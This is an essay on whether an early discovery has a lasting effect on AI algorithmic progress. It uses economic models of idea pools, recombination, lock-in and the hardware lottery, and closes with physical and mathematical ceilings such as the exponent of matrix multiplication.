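These figures also give a rough idea of how long an early lead would last. In Jones's equation, if effort grows just fast enough to keep percentage growth steady, a small percentage lead shrinks at the same rate as effort grows. Effort on chips grew by about 7% a year. A discovery that put chip density 10% ahead in 1971 would have left it about 5% ahead a decade later and only half a percent ahead by 2014. The lead shrinks eighteenfold even though the equation has no ceiling.

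The evidence is much weaker on whether a ceiling exists. The eighteenfold increase fits an endless field with the right φ, but it also fits a field whose ceiling is still far away. We know that transistor density on a flat chip has a limit from physics, not from the number of researchers, because transistors cannot be smaller than atoms. Yet chips have the lowest β of any case Jones reports, while corn and soybeans have values of around 6 or 7. A high β shows that further growth takes a lot of research, not that growth is nearly over.

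A field can stop advancing while many better techniques remain to be found, so even a complete stop doesn't prove that it has reached its ceiling. In Evenson and Kislev's model, people stop searching when one more trial would cost more than they expect to gain from it. Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted, but point out that the search would start again if trials became cheaper.

### A challenge from patents

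In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas have become harder to find. They argue that earlier researchers inferred a shortage of ideas from slow growth without measuring the ideas themselves. That inference works only if ideas always translate into growth at the same rate. Regulation or changes in competition, for example, could slow growth even if researchers found as many ideas as ever.

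Fort and colleagues matched patents to confidential census records covering all American companies with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, but fell among publicly listed companies, whose records many earlier studies used. When a company increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and by about 4.8% at the end. The link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but growth from other causes declined, especially after the early 2000s.

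Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case for a general audience, suggesting that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies may file more of them for legal or commercial reasons. Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents and citations from other companies, and both rose relative to research spending. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

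Research spending in their records tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. This fits the finding that growth takes more research than it used to, though they dispute the reason.

Their results are harder to reconcile with the model of search from a fixed distribution, which predicts that patents per unit of research should fall as draws accumulate. If patents per dollar have risen instead, patents may be a poor measure of records, or companies may have become better at getting patents. Earlier discoveries may also have improved later draws. In that case, even an idea that has since been surpassed can leave a lasting lead by helping others find better ones.

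## Pools that grow as discoveries are made

If discoveries open up others often enough, as the new speech architecture might, a field never runs out of improvements, and one early discovery can lead to many more. But a pool can also refill for decades and still run out, in which case the early discovery doesn't change where progress ends.

### The offspring number

Suppose the pool again has 100 improvements and a find rate of 0.1 a year, but finding one improvement can now make others findable. The *offspring number*, m, is the average number of new improvements that each find adds to the pool. In the original finite pool, m is zero. Here, new improvements have the same find rate and offspring number as the old ones.

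Each discovery removes one improvement from the pool and adds an average of m, so the average change is m − 1. Researchers find improvements at a yearly rate of h times the pool's size. The average size of the pool after t years is therefore N × e^((m−1)ht), which shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1.

If one group makes a find at the very start, the field is one improvement ahead, and its pool also changes by m − 1. By year t, each improvement in the starting pool leads on average to (e^((m−1)ht) − 1)/(m − 1) finds, counting itself, its offspring, their offspring and so on. Multiplying this by the change in the pool, m − 1, and adding the early find itself gives

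level gain at year t = e^((m−1)ht).

When m is exactly 1, the early find leaves the size of the pool unchanged and the field stays one improvement ahead.

| Offspring number (m) | Average finds by year 10 | Level gain, year 10 | Level gain, year 50 | Average final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 130 | 1.65 | 12.2 | No limit |

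The time saved is the same in every row. A field without the early find waits an average of 1/(Nh), or 1.2 months, for its first find. It then has one improvement in use and 99 others in the pool, plus any offspring of the first. The field with the early find started in the same position, so both fields have the same prospects from that point, an average of 1.2 months apart.

So even when discoveries make further discoveries possible, the early one puts the field only 1.2 months ahead on average. With m at 1.5, the field is 12 improvements ahead in year 50, but by then researchers are finding about 122 a year. The lead could still matter, because if each improvement raises algorithmic efficiency by 5%, 12 more make the field about 80% more efficient at that date.

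### Refilling with a fixed ceiling

Suppose each find adds an average of m new improvements to the pool. When m is below 1, each improvement in the starting pool leads on average to 1 + m + m² + ... finds, counting itself, or 1/(1 − m). A starting pool of 100 therefore yields an average final total of 200 when m is 0.5. Finding an improvement early doesn't change this average, because the improvement was already in the starting pool and leads to the same further improvements whenever someone finds it.

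The same-ceiling thesis can therefore be true even if research adds to the pool, as long as the pool refills too slowly to keep from running out and finding an improvement early doesn't change which other improvements it leads to.

The search takes longer when the pool grows. If one find in four makes two new improvements findable and the rest make none, m is 0.5 and the search lasts about 96 years on average instead of 52. The early find still ends the search 1.2 months sooner on average.

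Researchers can tell little from the number of finds about whether the pool is refilling. When m is 0.5, the average total follows exactly the same curve as it would for a fixed pool of 200 improvements with half the find rate. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know which discoveries depended on earlier ones.

Improvements can also differ widely in how many offspring they have, which an average doesn't show. Suppose one of the 100 is an architecture that allows 20 refinements, and none of the others has any offspring. Finding the architecture early puts the field one improvement ahead at first, and nearly eight ahead after ten years, as researchers find the refinements. The lead then falls to three improvements by year 30 and less than one by year 50. The field ends up with 120 improvements either way.

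But finding the architecture early ends the search about 3.6 years sooner on average, compared with about three weeks for any of the other 99. So when an early find opens up a whole line of work, the same-date thesis can be badly wrong even though the same-ceiling thesis is right.

### Combining ideas

The offspring number can also rise as a field advances. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Weitzman (1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to produce better varieties. A successful combination can then be used in further combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives the example of Edison's light bulb, which people could use in desk lamps and headlights once it worked.

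In the essay's example, 100 initial ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs work, testing them all produces 49 new ideas. There are then 149 ideas and 6,076 untested pairs, which produce about 61 more. After a few more rounds, each round produces so many ideas that all the earlier ones together are a negligible share of the total.

Each new idea can pair with every existing idea, so m in this example is 1% of the stock. That makes m about 1 when researchers have 100 ideas and 2.1 when they have 210. If researchers already had one of the 49 ideas at the start, they would still be one idea ahead after the first round. After five rounds they would be about 60 ahead, out of nearly 2,000.

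With a smaller stock, combining ideas under the same rule eventually stops producing new ones. A field that starts with 40 ideas reaches only about 55 on average before it runs out of pairs that work, because m never gets much above a half. Making a discovery earlier would not change that total.

Above the threshold, growth can be explosive. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) proves that, in one such model, the number of goods grows slowly at first and then becomes infinite in a finite time, provided that no good ever disappears. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, found that such explosions can happen when old inventions stay available for new combinations, but never when inventions go out of use on a characteristic time scale. AI methods do age, since a trick for training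 LSTMs may be of little use for training transformers.

### The cost of testing ideas

The main objection to these explosive models is that somebody has to test the combinations. Weitzman agrees, and *Recombinant Growth* concludes that growth is limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by people's ability to make them usable.

The essay illustrates this by supposing that each test costs $1 million. At that price, the entire output of the American economy in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. Researchers have 1.6 million untested pairs in one round and 153 million in the next. From then on, the number of pairs hardly matters, because nobody can afford to test most of them.

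The same objection applies to the table of offspring numbers. A constant find rate means that researchers work on every improvement in the pool at once, however large it gets. With m at 1.5, the same researchers would find 10 improvements a year at the start and 122 a year after 50 years. If they could find at most 10 a year, the pool would still grow, but most of it would be a backlog. The early find would then keep the field exactly one improvement ahead, instead of 12 ahead by year 50.

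The lead can still grow if new technologies help pay for research. In the essay's account of Weitzman's model, some of the income from each technology funds the development of more. The economy then grows at a constant percentage rate, and an early find could leave it ahead by a constant percentage. Weitzman also allows for growth to stop if ideas become harder to combine and progress depends heavily enough on them, or to explode if ideas become easier to combine.

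Jones finds it disappointing that the number of combinations barely affects the growth rate in Weitzman's model. In Jones's model, any set of ingredients can make a recipe, so adding one ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. Most are useless, but if recipe qualities follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, each doubling still adds about 0.7 to the quality of the best recipe. Finding an ingredient early makes one of these doublings happen sooner.

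This relies on researchers being able to sort through the recipes using almost no resources. According to the essay, progress in Jones's model would slow if exploring each recipe took real resources, since just 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as the observable universe has atoms. The essay also describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which people become worse at sorting through combinations as the number grows, and progress slows but never stops. The three researchers think AI could help for a while in some fields, but doubt that any AI could keep up with the number of combinations forever.

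*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) provides some direct evidence that combinations matter. It breaks down patented anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the chemical building blocks that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in new ways, and only 13% introduced a new group.

Teng then fitted a growth model to this market. As the stock of known groups grows, companies searching for new ones more often find groups that another company already has, like the coupon collector who keeps getting duplicates. Without recombination, growth in the model drops by 80% at first and eventually falls to zero. Rewarding companies for new combinations raises growth permanently, while rewarding them for new groups raises it only temporarily. This suggests that a field can keep advancing long after new building blocks have become rare,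 though the figures come from one fairly simple class of drugs.

### An urn with new colours

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues model discovery as drawing balls of different colours from an urn. After each draw, the ball goes back in with ρ (rho) extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls (ν is nu) of colours not yet in the urn go in as well. These stand for the *adjacent possible*, the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists.

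Since every new colour adds ν + 1 others, m is ν + 1, and the number of undiscovered colours never falls. Discovery still slows if ρ is greater than ν, because copies of familiar colours fill the urn faster than new colours do. In the long run, the number of colours discovered then grows in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power ν/ρ. If ν is 1 and ρ is 2, for example, it takes four times as many draws to double the number of discoveries. Jones's equation gives the same square-root growth when φ is −1, but here discovery slows because people spend more of their time on what they already know, not because anything has become harder to find.

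An early discovery has a more lasting effect in this model than in the pool with a constant find rate. It permanently adds to the supply of new colours while the urn holds few copies of old ones. When ρ is greater than ν, the lead it creates eventually grows roughly in proportion to the total number of discoveries. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) reports a related result, in which differences between histories grow in proportion to the average number of discoveries instead of averaging out. Real data show roughly the same pattern.

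Tria and colleagues tested the model on the words in texts, edits to Wikipedia, tags on websites and songs that people played online. In all four cases, the number of different items grew more slowly than the length of the record. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) reports that this number grew as the length raised to the power 0.45 for a collection of books and 0.78 for a set of tags. Doubling the length of the record therefore increases the number of different words by about 37% and the number of different tags by about 72%.

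In a simpler model, each step has its own chance of producing something new. Discovery could also slow in that model if the chance fell over time, but the model would not explain why related items came in clusters. When Tria and colleagues shuffled the records at random, the clusters weakened, which fits the idea that one novelty leads to another.

This evidence is indirect because the records contain only what people found, not what they could have found. Many of the novelties were also new only to the person who found them, as when a listener played an old song for the first time. The evidence is therefore far from a measurement of m for AI research.

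*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a version of this urn that can stop producing new colours altogether. In this version, the strength of both effects depends on how often colours have already been drawn.

Even an idea that eventually leads to many discoveries may not do so right away. Tria and colleagues point out that video sharing on the internet was impossible when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. Someone who thought of it then could not have started the discoveries that came after it.

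### Technologies that run dry

Other models combine many small finite pools. In *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (1993), Young assumes that each technology has a limited potential, which people realise by using it. Each bit of learning uses up some of that potential. Inventing a new technology works like the architecture with 20 refinements, because it gives people something new to learn.

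New technologies often start worse than the ones they eventually replace. The early steam engine was useful mainly for pumping water out of mines. In 1869, more than a century after James Watt's separate condenser, waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing.

In Young's model, the effect of an early invention depends on what is limiting progress. If invention is too expensive or markets are too small, nobody invents, and progress stops once people have learned all they can from existing technologies. An invention at that point would give them more to learn. If invention is cheap and markets are very large, inventions run ahead of people's experience in using them. Subsidising invention then has no effect on long-run growth, and an extra early invention would probably do little until experience caught up. Between these extremes, both invention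 and learning affect the pace of progress.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, give the example of film cameras, which manufacturers improved for decades with better lenses, light meters and shutters. Eventually little was left to improve, but digital cameras brought new problems to work on, such as image sensors and software. In their model, a company can improve its product until a random shock ends its ability to do so, at a rate of 10% a year in their numerical example. New companies then enter with new products, which refill the stock of possible improvements.

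Refilling the pool faster can slow progress. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, a 30% subsidy for research that creates new products lowers annual growth by 0.36 percentage points, because it weakens companies' incentive to improve the products they have. The same subsidy for improving existing products raises growth by 0.71 points.

In this model, each product line eventually runs out of improvements, but an early improvement can still matter after its own line is gone. New products start at a fixed fraction of the average quality already on the market, so raising that average gives later products a better start. For example, an early improvement to film cameras would let digital cameras start at a higher quality, preserving part of the lead after film cameras disappeared.

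Aghion and colleagues also consider a version in which a new product's starting quality is drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier products. Companies still improve their existing products, but these improvements add nothing to long-run growth. The gain from an early improvement would then disappear along with the product. Aghion and colleagues reject this version because other research found that companies' improvements to their existing products produced more than half of American productivity growth between 1983 and 2013.

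### Refilling and deepening

The two versions differ in whether research only refills the pool or also deepens it. *Refilling* adds new improvements of the same kind as the old ones, as when an architecture allows 20 refinements. *Deepening* means that knowledge from past discoveries makes whatever researchers try next better on average. The shifting distribution that Kortum suggested adding deepens the pool, but he warned that keeping the model's predictions consistent with the data would be a challenge.

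Deepening can make an early find much more important. In the search for optimisers, the benefit of a lucky find disappeared once somebody found a better optimiser. Suppose instead that researchers learn something from the lucky optimiser that adds 0.1 to the quality of every later draw. If quality is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the best optimiser stays about 0.1 better than it would have been, even after the lucky one is replaced.

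Without that lesson, researchers would need about 10% more draws to do as well. At a constant 1,000 draws a year, matching ten years of progress would take them about one extra year, and matching fifty years would take about five. The time saved keeps growing, whereas with refilling at a constant offspring number it never exceeds 1.2 months on average in the pool of 100.

This assumes that nobody else would ever learn the same lesson. If the rest of the field would have learned it in year 10, draws are equally good in both histories from then on. The gap in quality shrinks from 0.1 in year 10 to about 0.02 in year 50. But the early lesson has saved researchers about a year of work, so the field stays about a year ahead as long as they keep making 1,000 draws a year.

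## Whether the order of discovery can change the ceiling

The same-ceiling thesis relies on two premises, that researchers search until nothing is left and that no discovery puts another out of reach. If either premise fails, an early discovery can raise or lower the level at which progress ends.

### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a general version of the idea that the order doesn't matter, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

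Bostrom's view amounts to the same-ceiling thesis for technology as a whole. He accepts that funding one line of research instead of another can bring some capabilities sooner, but argues that the neglected ones still arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because better tools and knowledge make the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box, where the way someone pours determines where the sand piles up first, but the box fills in the end.

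The conjecture covers only "important basic" capabilities, a qualifier that the summary in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out. The qualifier matters for AI software because a field can have a basic capability, such as turning speech into text, without ever finding an architecture that would do it with half the computation. The conjecture could then be true even if the field's algorithmic efficiency stayed lower than it might have been.

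Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. That would lower the ceiling equally in every history, so the order of discovery wouldn't matter. Or people might never develop a technology within their reach, even though research continued, in which case the order could matter a great deal.

### Research that stops early

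The conjecture doesn't cover the case where research stops. If funding for the speech field ended after year 2, efficiency would stay at 8 times its starting value with the early architecture and 4 times without it. The early find would then double the final level, whereas it would make no difference by year 6 if research continued.

In the pool of 100 improvements, suppose research has a 1% chance each year of stopping for good. The chance that it stops before anyone else makes a particular find is 0.01/(0.01 + h), where h is the yearly rate at which others would make that find. If h is 0.1, the chance is about 9%, so an early find adds an average of 0.09 of an improvement to the final total. The chance is 17% for a hard improvement with a find rate of 0.05, and 1% for an easy one with a rate of 1. If the find rate starts at 0.1 but research effort triples every year, someone else makes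 the find within about two years on average, and the chance falls to about 2%.

The effect of an early find also depends on why research stops. If a government bans further work after a certain date, the field keeps whatever lead the early find has given it. If the government instead bans work beyond a certain level of performance, the field stops at that level with or without the early find, but may reach it sooner with the find.

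An early find can even lower the final level if people stop searching once another trial isn't worth its cost, as in Evenson and Kislev's model. Suppose that quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and that people stop once their best find reaches 6.9. A lucky early find of 7.0 would end the search. Without it, researchers would continue until a draw passed 6.9, and that draw would average 7.9.

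These effects can change the ceiling only if research never resumes. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes several promising chips built for neural networks in the 1990s. They didn't last, because each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to pay for it. That work stopped long before anyone had exhausted its possibilities, but neural networks got suitable chips in the following decade, so the interruption delayed progress without changing where it could end.

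Bostrom thinks a permanent halt would be hard to bring about deliberately. Enough people would have to want it, every country and underground group would have to stop the work, and the policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years. A catastrophe could also stop research, but all recorded collapses have been local, and Bostrom finds it hard to imagine one that people survive but can never rebuild from. Human extinction would be permanent, but nobody would be left to benefit from the higher final level.

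That standard is much stricter than most decisions about AI require. Bostrom would count a fifty-year halt as a delay, but for someone planning the next twenty years it has the same effect as a lower ceiling.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Research can also continue indefinitely while everyone works on the same approach. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how this could happen without anyone making a mistake. In his model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology improves as more people adopt it.

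The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical version. At the start, technology A is worth 10 to half the adopters and B is worth 8. For the other half, the values are reversed. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who initially preferred B do better with A. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing, which Arthur calls *lock-in*.

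Adopters arrive in random order, so each one raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability until one side is 21 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one runs out of money. If A starts with a lead of d, its chance of winning is (21 + d)/42, which is 50% with no lead and 74% with a lead of ten. So a technology that arrives slightly early can have a much better chance of taking over permanently.

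In this version neither technology is better for everybody, so lock-in doesn't clearly lower the ceiling. Arthur also considered a case in which it does, where all adopters have the same preferences but B improves three times as fast as A.

| Previous adoptions of the technology | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
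| 90 | 19 | 31 |

If both are available from the start, the first adopter chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. That makes A even better for the next adopter, so nobody ever chooses B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it instead.

Suppose that only B exists at first, and that A appears after 30 people have adopted B. B is then worth 13 to the next adopter and A only 10, so everyone stays with B. But if A appears when only 10 people have adopted B, B is worth just 7 to the next adopter, and everyone switches to A. Finding A early has then permanently lowered the level the field reaches. Finding B early could raise that level just as much, by giving B time to improve before A arrives.

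Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, suggests that petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time. Manufacturers then put their effort into petrol. Some later engineering studies suggested that steam might have been as good or better with equal development, but nobody can be sure because it never received that development.

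### The hardware lottery

The best-known argument of this kind in AI is Hooker's *hardware lottery*, which holds that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Training a network involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time spent too long moving those numbers to and from memory. In the 2000s, researchers began to use graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and films. GPUs can do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team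 did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The lottery may continue because manufacturers now design chips for the methods that won. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. A new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so companies had good reason to design for methods that already had customers. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop in which the transformer's efficiency on GPUs attracts better tools and more investment, which can make its dominance look inevitable.

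An early architecture that suits today's chips could therefore lower the ceiling by making a better architecture too expensive to try. One could also raise the ceiling if it led manufacturers to support a more promising approach. But the evidence for a lower ceiling is weak. Neural networks eventually succeeded, so their history shows a long delay rather than a permanent loss. *The Giant Hippocampus* acknowledges that the transformer's good fit with GPUs doesn't prove any alternative was better.

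Such cases are difficult to learn from, though, because people recognise that an idea lost the lottery only after somebody has revived it. A better approach that had lost permanently would probably look like any other failed idea.

### Whether incentives undo lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that people stay with a worse technology when they could profitably replace it. As Puffert explains their argument, anyone who can see that another technology will be better has a reason to promote it. Its owner, if it has one, can sell it below cost at first and raise the price once it has improved.

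Arthur's second example shows what this would cost. If nobody has adopted either technology yet, the owner of B has to compensate the first 20 adopters for choosing it over A, at a total cost of 63 on the table's scale. B is then as attractive as A. If 60 people already use A, the owner has to compensate 40 adopters, at a total cost of 246. The cost keeps rising as long as A keeps improving.

In a finite pool, A eventually runs out of improvements. If that happens when A is worth 16, the loss from switching stays at 246 however long the field waits. Researchers working on A then have nothing left to find, so they have more reason to try something else. Arthur recognised that lock-in is no longer certain if the gains from experience run out. For example, in the version with two kinds of adopter, suppose experience could never add more than 1.5 to either technology. People who prefer B would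 then get at least 10 from it and at most 9.5 from A, so they would never switch to A.

Still, somebody has to suspect that B is better before it has improved, and Puffert points out that people choosing between new technologies rarely have such foresight. Early railway builders did not know how traffic would develop, and by the 1870s North America had six widely used track gauges. Once demand for long-distance traffic grew, the railways adopted a common gauge fairly quickly. Spain, however, still had a different gauge from France, because converting its network would have cost an estimated $5 billion.

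Whoever pays for the change also has to receive enough of the benefit. British railways used small, outdated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although one historian estimates that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The mines and other customers owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most wagons were replaced. The change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

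Even when everyone knows about a better option, switching to it may not be worthwhile. Estimates of the efficiency lost by using standard QWERTY keyboards range from about 2% to 10%, which may never justify retraining everyone who types. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call this a market failure, but their argument does not defend the same-ceiling thesis in such cases, because a field can make sensible decisions throughout and still stay below the level it would have reached with a different start.

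For AI, small losses probably matter little. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 10% loss amounts to about a month of progress. A loss of a factor of ten would give companies a strong incentive to switch, and a large company can change its own architecture without waiting for others. Chips are harder to change. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPUs remain dominant even where rival hardware matches or exceeds their specifications, partly because so much software depends on them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues more hopefully that researchers can develop algorithms for future chips before those chips are widely available, and so help create a market for them.

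The incentives are therefore likely to undo a large, visible loss, but they are much less reliable if nobody has developed the alternative far enough to know what the field is missing.

### Lost and secret knowledge

An early discovery cannot have a lasting effect if people forget it. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837, but never built it, partly because he could not get precise enough parts. According to Hooker, no continuous path led from Babbage's work to modern computing. Other people rediscovered ideas such as memory and conditional branching, which lets a program choose its next step, about a century later. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a neural network during training, also had several inventors, in 1963, 1976 and 1988.

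These cases support the same-ceiling thesis, since the ideas came back. Forgetting can lower the level a field reaches, but it doesn't by itself make the order of discovery matter. Suppose researchers forget each known improvement in the pool of 100 at a rate of 0.01 a year and can find it again at the usual rate of 0.1. In the long run, they know about 91 improvements at any time instead of 100. An early find doesn't change that number, and its level gain disappears slightly faster than it would without forgetting, falling to 0.33 after ten years instead of 0.37. The order matters only if a lost idea becomes impossible to recover or nobody ever looks for it again.

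Secrecy is different because the knowledge still exists but only some people can use it. Suppose two AI companies that share nothing both stop searching the pool in year 30. On average, each has found about 95 of the 100 improvements and together they have found about 99.75, so sharing would bring both almost to the ceiling. If one company publishes an early find, both have it permanently, but if it keeps the find secret, there is a 5% chance that the other will never have it.

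A secret early find could also lower the whole field's final level. If it gave one company such an advantage that its rivals closed, fewer people would be left to search for everything else. But this would change the ceiling only if no later group ever took up the abandoned work, a condition that is hard to meet when the possible rewards are large.

Isolation can have a similar effect to secrecy. *No True Scotland*, an essay on technological history, collects cases of premodern societies that developed surprisingly different technologies, and argues that there may be more workable paths than people assume. It also raises the question of how relevant these cases are to the modern era. AI companies keep secrets, but they hire from one another and often use the same chips, so they are much less likely to stay on separate paths for centuries.

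## What limits AI software and how far off the limits are

In the pool of 100 improvements, the ceiling was the point at which nothing was left to find. In real fields, people use "ceiling" for several different limits, and a later discovery can raise only some of them.

| Kind of ceiling | Example | Can a later discovery raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The least energy that can erase one bit of information | No, but another kind of technology may avoid it |
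| Limit of one method | The top speed of a propeller aircraft | Yes, by replacing the method |
| Limit of one component | Chip code that already runs at half the speed the chip allows | Only by changing the chip or doing without that code |
| Proved limit | The fewest multiplications that can multiply two large matrices | No, but people may be able to solve a different problem instead |

### Physical limits and the limits of a method

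Erasing information takes energy, which limits how efficient chips can become. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits, a figure known as Landauer's limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use this limit in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* to estimate how much chips could improve. A calculation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. One joule could therefore power about 3 × 10^19 calculations. Today's chips manage about 10^13 per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

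No discovery will change Landauer's limit, but it applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so it could in principle use less energy per operation than the limit.

The present way of building chips has a much closer limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that it allows only about a 200-fold improvement. Engineers would need a new approach to get beyond that, as aircraft designers did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one.

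### Progress in one component

A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, and the whole system speeds up by less. If the kernel accounts for half the computing time of a training run, making it perfectly efficient shortens the run by only a quarter.

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for a system with two parts that both have to run:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Because efficiency is the inverse of computation, the formula adds up the computation each part uses. Suppose each part starts with an efficiency of 2 and uses 50 units of computation, and researchers then improve only the second part.

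| Efficiency of the second part | Total computation | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.00 | |
| 4 | 75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 62.5 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 56.3 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 53.1 | 1.88 | 6% |

Even if the second part became a million times better, the whole system would still be slightly less than twice as efficient as at the start. If that part had used 90 of the 100 units instead of 50, the limit would have been ten times the starting efficiency.

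If AI can speed up research on the second part but not the first, progress may accelerate for a while, because better AI improves the second part, which in turn improves AI. But each doubling of the second part adds less to the whole than the one before, so the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI is likely to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with work that takes many, such as designing an architecture.

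One component's ceiling holds back the whole system only while the other component stays the same. Once the second component has reached 32, doubling it adds 3% to overall efficiency, but doubling the first adds 89%. The effect of an early advance therefore depends heavily on which component is the bottleneck when it arrives. When a growth spurt fades, the field may also seem to be running out of ideas even though only one component has little left to gain.

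### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians have now found the exact limit on how efficiently matrices (grids of numbers) can be multiplied, an operation that AI relies on. The method taught in school takes n³ multiplications to multiply two grids of n rows and n columns. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

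People have both underestimated and overestimated how fast matrices can be multiplied. For centuries they thought that multiplying two n-by-n matrices took at least n³ multiplications, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven. The same method works on larger matrices split into blocks, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

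Over the following decades, researchers lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). By then, many of them expected the true exponent to be 2. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues were extremely confident of this, although Aaronson saw no strong argument for it.

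Much of that progress came from the laser method. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) proved that the method in its existing form could not reach 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could not reach 2.3078. These limits applied only to the laser method and its variants. A modified laser method has since passed the first limit, reaching 2.3713. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI passed the second, getting below 2.258 with new ideas based on multiplying polynomials (expressions such as 3 + 2x + x²). In early October it reached 9/4, or 2.25.

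OpenAI's proof showed that 9/4 was achievable but did not give an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave one. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved that no combination of the new method's ingredients could do better than 9/4. This was the same kind of result as the one from 2014, so it was natural to expect another method to beat 9/4 too.

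In November, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can beat 9/4. The proof shows that such an algorithm could repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows, which is impossible. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof's computer-checkable version, which passed two separate checking programs. Aaronson was more shocked that anyone could prove a limit above 2 at all.

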